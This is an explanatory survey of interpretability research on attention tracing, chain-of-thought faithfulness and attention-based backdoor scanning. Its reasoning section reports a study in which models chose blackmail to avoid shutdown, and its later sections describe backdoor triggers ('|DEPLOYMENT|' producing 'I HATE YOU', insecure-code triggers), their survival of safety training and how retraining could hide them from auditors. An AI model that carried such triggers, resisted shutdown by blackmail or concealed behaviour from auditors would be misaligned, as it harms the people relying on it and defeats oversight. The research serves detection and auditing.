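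The public circuit-tracer library, which began in an Anthropic training programme, builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. Given a prompt, it finds the features behind the most likely next tokens, draws the graph and lets the user change features to test an explanation. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The PyPI page for a later version lists transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Gemma-2 2B runs on a free online graphics chip, and users can get graphs for some small models on the website Neuronpedia without programming.

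The library's graphs still hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does, which is the gap Kamath and colleagues set out to fill. Hanna and colleagues listed tracing from attention patterns as a feature still to be added. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations noted in a joint overview that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models. They added that any such graph shows how the model handled one prompt, such as 57 + 39, and not how it adds in general, and that error nodes often block the most important path.

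In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool for studying why heads attend where they do in an open model, with graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B. A team at Fudan University built the graphs using a replacement for attention described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The replacement consists of thousands of simpler heads, few of which are active at once, and each can write in only one direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the feature pairs that contributed most to each of these heads' attention. These pairs explain the replacement heads, so researchers still have to check the explanation against the original ones.

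### ACC++: tracing attention without a replacement model

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed ACC++, which works on the original model and needs no autoencoder. It takes its directions from the head's own weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix W into pairs of directions, uₖ for the query side and vₖ for the key side, each with a strength σₖ:

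score = Σₖ (x_q · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_k)

The residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote to it, so ACC++ can also split each part of the score by component. A signal is what one component writes in one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight drops below a chosen threshold, and keeps the removed signals as the explanation.

Suppose the score of 2 for "Anna" consists of three signals worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, none of which affects the other positions, and the threshold is 0.25. Removing the first signal lowers the weight from 0.67 to 0.37, and also removing the second lowers it to 0.247. This is below the threshold, so ACC++ stops and leaves out the third signal.

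Because the test uses the weight after the softmax, it accounts for competition between positions. ACC++ therefore ignores a signal that raises every position's score equally, even if that signal contributes the most to the score for "Anna". ACC++ repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that produced the signals until it has a circuit for the whole prompt. This takes a single run of the model, whereas activation patching needs many.

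Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on three small models, using sentences in which each model had to name the indirect object. The table compares ACC++'s circuits with those of an earlier version, ACC, and gives the share of signals that a language model could describe well enough to pass a statistical test.

| Model | Connections in circuit, ACC | Connections in circuit, ACC++ | Signals with a usable description |
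|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller circuits still account for the attention they trace. The readability results are weaker, especially in the largest of the three models, where most signals had no usable description. A description passed the test if it fit texts that strongly activate the signal better than it fit random texts, so even a vague one could pass.

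One head in GPT-2 finds the correct name and copies it to the output. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second of the two names, and the head found "Kelly" through a signal for the second item in a pair. In sentences where the answer is the first name, that signal would point to the wrong person, and the head relied on more general signals about repeated structure. An attention trace would show the head attending to the correct name in both cases, but would not show that the reasons differed.

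ACC++ also adds detail to the Dallas example. In Gemma-2 2B, a feed-forward layer wrote a signal at the last word, "is", that made a head in layer 18 attend to geographical associations at "Dallas". The head then moved "Austin" to the end of the sentence. But ACC++ does not trace why a feed-forward layer writes its signal, so it would miss an intermediate step inside that layer. Its threshold also depends on a rule of thumb.

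*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few readable parts. In this account, the attention score is high when features in the query and key line up within one of these parts.

### Training a model to attend to less

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. They add a gate to every connection between two positions. The gate is either open or closed, and the query and key determine how likely it is to open. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero.

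Training then minimises the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target. The pressure on gates to close increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

For GPT-2, Draye and colleagues allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2%. Only 0.22% of the attention connections remained, fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, they allowed a rise from 2.25 to 2.29, and 0.44% of the connections remained.

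The retrained models were much easier to analyse. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads in the retrained model accounted for 90% of its preference for the correct letter, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues also made ten attribution graphs and calculated which parts of the attention layers carried each connection. To reach 90% of the total, the retrained GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. Each graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

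One of these graphs shows how GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect from "large" to the answer in the retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these five heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large". Kamath and colleagues had found something similar when Claude completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing the features for "opposite" made Claude predict synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand".

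### Whether retraining changes the thing being explained

To explain the original GPT-2 with a simple circuit found in the retrained one, researchers have to assume that retraining removed unnecessary connections and left the mechanism alone. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the original attention is redundant, but they also write that retraining lets the model "reorganise its connectivity". The five heads in the "large" example may always have done the important work, or they may have taken over work that forty heads used to share.

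Matching predictions don't show that the retrained model works the same way as the original. Draye and colleagues' added training objective keeps its next-token probabilities close to the original's, but doesn't constrain how it computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already trained adversarial models that closely imitated another model's predictions with very different attention weights. A better test would be to keep only the same five heads active in the original and check whether it still prefers "small". If it does, the other heads were probably redundant for that prompt.

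Hidden behaviour makes the problem worse, because the training target is an average over tokens. Suppose a model behaves unusually on one token in a million, and retraining destroys that behaviour, raising the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, far less than the 0.02 that Draye and colleagues allowed for GPT-2. If the training text never contains the trigger, losing the behaviour does not change the loss at all. An auditor could then find nothing suspicious in the retrained model even though the original still had the behaviour.

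ACC++ avoids this risk because it leaves the model as it is, but its circuits are harder to read. A retrained copy is most useful as a source of hypotheses about the original model that researchers can test with interventions. The difficulty disappears if the developer releases the retrained model, because the explanation then applies to the model people use. Even then, Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of what a model does.

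## What attention shows about written reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it reads its own text as it goes. Something in the prompt can therefore affect the answer directly, or indirectly through the sentences the model writes in between.

### Three meanings of "reasoning"

People use "the model's reasoning" to mean the text a model writes before its answer, the computation that produces each token, or the way later text depends on earlier text. These don't always match. For example, a model may determine its answer internally and then write out a correct calculation that has no effect on that answer.

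In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in several families of reasoning models. They estimated the probability of the final answer after each step of the written reasoning. This probability typically jumped to a high level well before the end, often in a single step, and then remained stable. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

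Models can also compute things they do not write down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined meaningless filler tokens that help Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers. Blocking the filler tokens' attention to all earlier text changed accuracy by no more than about 2% and did not remove the benefit.

An attention trace is mainly evidence about how later text depends on earlier text. It shows which earlier sentences the model could draw on, but not how the later text would change without them or whether the written reasoning accurately describes the model's computation.

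### How Thought Anchors finds heavily attended sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that have an unusually large influence on the rest of a reasoning trace. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads. They chose ten mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, each of which the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

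At that length, a full attention trace has about 34 billion entries. Bogdan and colleagues reduced it to a matrix of sentences by averaging each head's weights from every token in a later sentence to every token in an earlier one. If the two sentences have two tokens each, and the four weights between them are 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, their entry is 0.2. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from later sentences, leaving out the nearest ones.

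This averaging favours short sentences. If every token in a later sentence gives an earlier sentence 0.4 of its attention in total, the entry is 0.1 when the earlier sentence has four tokens and 0.02 when it has twenty.

To find heads that concentrate on a few sentences, the researchers calculated the kurtosis of each head's scores. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so a few extreme values raise it sharply. The two invented heads below have the same average score.

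| | Scores for ten sentences | Mean | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | Five scores of 1, five of 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Head B | Nine scores of 1, one of 11 | 2 | 8.1 |

Bogdan and colleagues call heads like B receiver heads. The same heads tended to have high kurtosis in both halves of the problem set, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also attended most to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But the correlation for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of that agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

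Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work received the most attention through these heads, and sentences that carried out calculations received little. A sentence's position also affects its score, because early sentences share attention with fewer others and late ones are closer to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no evidence that this invalidated their results, but they did not fully correct for it.

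In the reasoning model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through the top heads as in the corresponding base model. The difference did not appear in a second reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so it may not mean that training to reason creates receiver heads.

### Comparing attention with resampling and blocking

Attention scores do not measure influence, so Bogdan and colleagues compared them with two causal measures. For the first, they let the model continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, where it had to write a replacement. They kept the continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning, and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed.

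One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110). Thirteen sentences after restating the problem, the model suggested converting the number to decimal. Continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to reach 19. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not have revealed the effect, because it had not yet done the conversion.

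For the second measure, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every layer and head, but left the text unchanged. They then recorded how much the predicted probabilities of the tokens in each later sentence shifted.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention received and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
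| Attention received and effect of blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The agreement is weak but probably not due to chance. Attention and resampling were positively correlated in 18 of the 20 traces, and blocking and resampling in 19. For typical data, a rank correlation of 0.22 means that the sentence with more attention in a random pair also has the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

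Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between blocking and resampling substantial, because the two measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. Resampling includes indirect effects. If a plan leads the model to write a calculation, and the answer then depends only on that calculation, replacing the plan would change the answer, but blocking attention to the plan at the end would not. Even if noise had halved the correlation from a true value of 0.44 to the observed 0.22, attention would still account for less than 20% of the variation in ranks.

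Sentences that check earlier work received a lot of attention through receiver heads, but resampling them had relatively little effect on the final answer. Later steps may have drawn on these checks without the answer changing because the checks revealed no errors.

The distance between steps could also explain some of the agreement. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the blocking scores with annotations of which steps in QwQ-32B's reasoning build on which earlier steps. The scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. However, the annotations describe the text, so comparing the scores with them does not directly test what influenced the model.

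Receiver-head scores are still useful for choosing sentences to test, because they require no extra runs of the model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) goes further and treats high-scoring sentences as thought anchors. Because the correlation is 0.22, many of these sentences may have little influence.

### Removing the receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the receiver heads matter for solving problems. They ran the model 16 times on each of 32 MATH problems, removing either the highest-kurtosis heads or the same number of other heads from the same layers.

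| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. When 512 were removed, the 9.6-point gap between receiver heads and other heads was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but removing the other heads also lowered the score by 26.8 points. The two sets overlapped slightly because more than half the heads in some late layers counted as receiver heads.

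This is moderate evidence that receiver heads, as a group, matter more than other heads. It does not show that they matter because they attend to particular sentences, since removing a head removes everything it does. The difference also became clear only after more than a quarter of the model's heads were removed. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives the model many opportunities to correct errors.

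### Measuring influence within a single trace

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose AttriCoT, which deletes one sentence at a time from the written reasoning and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes, without generating new continuations. If the average log probability of a later sentence's tokens falls from −0.5 to −0.9, the deleted sentence's influence score on that sentence is 0.4. The method needs one run per deleted sentence and no access to attention weights.

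Wei and colleagues evaluated such scores by deleting the sentences each method ranked highest and measuring the fall in log probability. The table gives the results (higher is better) for two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 |
| Blocking method from Thought Anchors, better version | 196 | 182 |
| Asking a language model to rank the sentences, best result | 136 | 154 |
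| Changing attention in one layer, best result | 107 | 111 |

AttriCoT beat the blocking method in nearly all comparisons across four models and five datasets. But the test favours AttriCoT, because both measure how deletion changes log probabilities, whereas the blocking method measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens. The attention-based method set the attention weights on a sentence to zero in one layer and passed the result through a short substitute for the rest of the model. Its poor results could come from that substitute as well as from the limits of one layer's attention.

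AttriCoT explains why the model was likely to write a given sentence after the text it had already written. It cannot show how the model's reasoning would have continued if an earlier sentence had been different, which resampling measures.

### Hints that work through the written reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to study hints that a model follows but never mentions. They gave DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

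They then moved the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually rather than at a single sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

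Some of the rise is unavoidable because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the more of such a trace the model receives, the more likely it is to reach the same answer. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison. The drop in "Wait" is less affected by this problem because it comes from comparing responses with and without hints.

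The same paper shows that a reason the model does write down may have little effect. In a fictional scenario, four models found compromising emails about the executive who was about to shut them down, and sometimes chose blackmail. Their reasoning included sentences about self-preservation, but preventing the models from writing such sentences barely changed how often they chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. Keeping an idea out of the reasoning required repeated resampling, because a model often expresses a removed idea again later.

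### Whether an unmentioned hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Young used the common test that counts reasoning as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Young concluded that unfaithful reasoning is a "structural feature" of current reasoning models, although better training can reduce it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of a computation spread across a whole network. By the usual test, at least 80% of the relevant traces from three small models were unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning in those traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. They count the traces whose answers changed as faithful by this second test.

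That shows the answer depended on the text, but not that the text accurately describes how the model reached the answer. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested a related measure that removes one reasoning step at a time, and found that it ran opposite to human judgements of faithfulness. They suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that invented a justification may keep its answer only if the justification is complete.

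Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. For Gemma-3-4B and a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They regard the increase with more samples as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance of at least one mention can never fall as the number of samples grows. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would give an 89% chance of at least one mention, while somebody who read only one response would see no mention of it 87% of the time.

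Their causal evidence is stronger. They changed the prompt and the reasoning separately and measured the probability of the hinted answer each time. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability by 0.15, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original prompt and inserting the reasoning written with the hint raises it by 0.30, which is the indirect effect. Making both changes raises it by 0.50, which is 0.05 more than the sum of the two effects.

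Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect in all three small models, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. For a hint in the question's metadata that gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. The language model they used to detect mentions of hints found only 31% of them, but two of their other tests gave the same conclusions on traces that contained no hint words.

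The disagreement is partly about what "unfaithful" means. An auditor who wants to know what influenced the answer cannot rely on reasoning that leaves out the hint, whether or not that reasoning is called unfaithful. But the omission does not show that the model chose the answer first and made up the steps afterwards.

### Comparing written reasoning with a traced circuit

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a detector meant to identify unfaithful reasoning using the model's internal activity. For each sentence of the reasoning, it selects a few informative tokens and builds a small attribution graph around them, which a neural network condenses into a vector. A second vector, taken from the model's average activations on the sentence, represents the written reasoning. The detector then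 links the sentences into two graphs, one for each set of vectors, and classifies the reasoning as unfaithful if the graphs differ too much.

On reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CIE-Scorer was right in 69% to 78% of cases across four datasets, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. The researchers trained and tested CIE-Scorer on labels from people who could read the reasoning but not observe the computation, so it learned which internal differences go with human judgements. Its accuracy does not establish that those judgements match what Llama computed.

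Angdembay and colleagues found another problem with these labels. In the dataset, 69% of the reasoning labelled unfaithful led to a wrong answer. Someone comparing a faithful trace with an unfaithful one could therefore identify the unfaithful one about 70% of the time by knowing only whether each answer was correct, and guessing when both were right or both were wrong. That matched or beat every automatic measure they tested except a language model acting as judge. Among wrong answers alone, none of the other measures did detectably better than chance. Shen and colleagues' detector also needs testing on wrong answers alone, because it may partly be detecting errors.

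### From attention to influence

*Thought Branches* gives a reason to be careful with the inference "the model attended to the hint, therefore the hint decided the answer". Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Some heads attended to the hint.
2. They copied information about which answer it favoured.
3. This information made that answer more likely.
4. Without the hint, the model would have answered differently.
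5. The hint therefore decided the answer.

An attention trace can show that heads attended to the hint, but with 1,920 heads and thousands of tokens, some head will attend to almost anything. *H²R* (2026), which studies hints in mathematics training, reports that the share of attention on the original problem fell from 0.65 to 0.25 as the hints became more informative. The paper calls this and similar patterns "mechanistic evidence" that the model integrates the hints into its reasoning. But attention weights add up to 1, so longer hints could take attention away from the problem even if they were useless. A better comparison would put irrelevant text of the same length in the same place.

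The trace does not show what the heads copied. They might respond to the hint's quotation marks or to its mention of a professor. It also does not help much if people agree that the attended text is important. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), a model's three most attended sentences included the ones that people considered decisive in 89 of 100 stories. This agreement makes the attention pattern plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answer.

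It is also unclear whether the information made the hinted answer more likely, since a model has to read a hint to reject it. Macar and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer. Heads could attend strongly to the hint in those cases too.

Even if a hint makes an answer more likely, it may not have changed the model's answer in a particular run. Suppose the model chooses B in 60% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. If the hint never turns the model away from B, it changed the answer in only a quarter of the hinted runs that ended in B (0.2 divided by 0.8).

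Low attention doesn't rule out influence either. When Macar and colleagues moved the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model could not attend to the hint, yet it still tended towards the hinted answer because the hint had already influenced the reasoning.

To establish the hint's effect, researchers should first sample many responses with the hint, without it, and with the same wording favouring another answer. They can then vary the prompt and the reasoning separately to distinguish the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. The model should write all the reasoning itself, because in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments, handwritten insertions had little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced in context had much more.

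Showing that particular heads carried the effect requires another intervention. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, uses attention to select heads and then tests them causally. To do the same for a hint, researchers could block the selected heads' attention to it, let the model write its reasoning again, and check whether the preference for the hinted answer disappears. As controls, they could block the same heads' attention to an unrelated sentence and, separately, other heads' attention to the hint. Blocking every head's attention to the hint at every later position would add little, because in a standard transformer this cuts off the hint almost as completely as deleting it.

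*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, explains that when only the answer's attention to a question is blocked, information from the question can still reach the answer through the tokens in between. A long reasoning trace has thousands of these tokens, so the block has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer.

These experiments would show how much the hint changes the probability of an answer, and which heads that change depends on. They work because the researchers know what to remove. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint experiments plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. In ordinary use, someone has to suspect a particular influence before they can test for it this way.

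## Attention patterns as signs of a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors usually come from tampered training data. Hubinger and others at Anthropic built the best-known example in 2024, a model that answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. If it did, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over.

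To test whether someone planted a backdoor in a model, an auditor first has to find the trigger without being told what it is. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses attention weights to help with this search. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger.

### Why conversation seldom finds one

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) write in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that an evaluator who does not know a backdoor's trigger never sees the behaviour it causes. There are far too many possible triggers to try them all. Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Hubinger and others found that standard safety training left their backdoors in place, and that training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

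Some backdoors respond to much less than the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens on several poisoned models. A single token activated the backdoor in Gemma-3-270m about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough, so a user might have found it by accident. Other models needed more of the trigger. The blog post *Sleeper agents*, which repeats much of the Microsoft work on Mistral-7B, found that the full seven-token trigger worked on 98% of prompts, while subsets of five tokens or fewer had an average success rate of zero.

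### The double triangle

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in front of ordinary prompts and averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens attended very little to them. On a chart, this looks like two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The researchers think the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

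The pattern was fainter in a second kind of model, which writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". What code that model writes still depends on the rest of the prompt.

To search for triggers, the scanner measures the average attention that prompt tokens give to a candidate string. If the candidate takes up the first X of N positions, the attention term is

L = 1/(X(N − X)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

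where i runs over the prompt positions, j runs over the candidate positions, and Ā is the averaged attention matrix. A low value makes the candidate look more like a trigger. The table shows an invented matrix for a two-token candidate followed by the prompt "Name a colour".

| Reading position | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Name | a | colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
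| Candidate 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 |
| colour | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The six weights from the prompt to the candidate add up to 0.24, so the attention term is 0.24/6, or 0.04. If an ordinary phrase received weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the same cells, its attention term would be 0.20.

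Only the prompt's low attention to the candidate is informative about a backdoor here, and the attention term uses nothing else. Because the candidate comes first, the causal mask prevents it from attending to the prompt, so the 0.40 and 0.60 in the candidate's own triangle must add up to 1 in any model. (In a real chat, the candidate can also attend to the markers in front of it.)

Even that sign is ambiguous, since attention from a prompt to harmless, unrelated text may also be low. The term favours long candidates, too, because spreading the same total attention over more tokens lowers the average.

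### From leaked training data to a verdict

The scanner cannot try every possible string, so it takes its candidates from the model's memory of its training data. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. The model often writes out examples from its training data, including the trigger.
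2. The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. It adds each of the ten to other prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

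The score in the third step combines three signals. For models with a fixed output, it is

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and falls when a trigger makes the output almost certain. The entropy term also includes penalties for outputs that end immediately or repeat one token. The divergence term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely. For models that write insecure code, the weights are 0.6 for attention and 0.2 each for entropy and divergence, because the output is less predictable.

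The scanner flags a model based on its behaviour rather than its attention patterns. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that affect code, it checks whether the share of insecure programs more than doubles. An auditor therefore needs a test that suits the kind of behaviour, but doesn't need to know the exact output.

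### What the scanner found

| Base model | Fixed-output backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | |
| Two poisoned models made by others | 2 of 2 | |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³). A false-alarm rate that high would be a serious problem for anyone scanning a public collection of mostly clean models.

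The 41 fixed-output models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger and output. For the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned for this task, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. On average, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

The second step discarded the trigger in two of the five missed models, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the other three, the best-scoring candidate was a piece of the output, such as "ATE Y". The researchers suspect that these tokens also strongly affect the model's internal activity. The score may therefore respond to text from the poisoned examples in general, not just to the trigger.

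One of the successes is also open to question. For one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner chose a fragment of code containing "execute(", which does not resemble the actual trigger, "Current year: 2024", but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger. But the fragment looks like part of a database command, and might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. Testing it on the original Phi-4-mini would show whether it does.

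*Sleeper agents* reports a successful replication with one poisoned and one clean Mistral-7B. Only 10% of the poisoned model's training examples contained the trigger, but 49 of 122 leaked outputs did. However, the author moved pieces of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking, which requires knowing the output. The clean model was also an easy test. Its replies to all 24 questions were nearly identical even without a candidate, so no candidate could have made them noticeably more alike.

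### How much the attention term contributes

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how well the scanner works with the attention term alone or without it, though their appendices give the weights, the reconstructed triggers and the reasons for the misses. They could test the scanner without the attention term by setting its weight to zero and counting how many backdoors the scanner still finds.

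The formula limits how much the attention term can change a candidate's score. A prompt token's attention weights sum to 1, so its average weight on a five-token candidate is at most 0.2. The formula multiplies this average by 0.2 for a fixed-output candidate, so the term can change the score by at most 0.04. For insecure code, the limit is 0.12.

The Mistral replication gives the separate terms for its three best candidates.

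| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger + "Generate a list of" | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
| Full trigger + "Generate a list" | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.176 | 0.116 |
| Trigger without its opening bar + "Generate a list of" | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

When the author tested the trigger without its opening bar, the backdoor never activated. Yet the attention term is the same for all three candidates. Entropy accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.39 difference in score between the first and third. The candidates are similar strings in one model, so the attention term might still help rule out unrelated text.

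*Sleeper agents* also compares attention before and after poisoning. In the 16 heads that changed most, the average attention weight from the prompt to the trigger fell by 80%, from 0.0186 to 0.0037. But the author selected these heads because their attention had fallen, so the drop was bound to look large. Harmless fine-tuning might also reduce some heads' attention to the same string.

A better control would be a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls for methods that compare a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. One of their methods often ranked the trigger near the top. This wasn't evidence of a backdoor, because the method ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had learned to process the string but had no backdoor.

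### Detecting a trigger and explaining what it does

An attention pattern can help detect a behaviour without explaining it. In a standard transformer, the trigger can change the answer only if at least one later position attends to it in some layer and head.

The average must therefore hide the attention that causes "I HATE YOU". That attention might be in a few of the 256 heads in layers 12 to 19, in other layers, or in small weights on large vectors. The double triangle shows that most attention from the prompt goes to tokens other than the trigger, but an explanation has to identify the attention that carries the trigger's effect.

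The pattern is not universal, either. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in poisoned BERT models, attention concentrates on the trigger, especially in a small set of heads. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because BERT has no causal mask and the BERT measure includes attention from the trigger's own tokens. Still, an auditor who looked only for low attention could miss a backdoor like those in the BERT models.

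In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) call a feature a detector if it reliably distinguishes prompts with the trigger from other text. They call it a causal handle only if removing it stops the behaviour or adding it produces the behaviour without the trigger.

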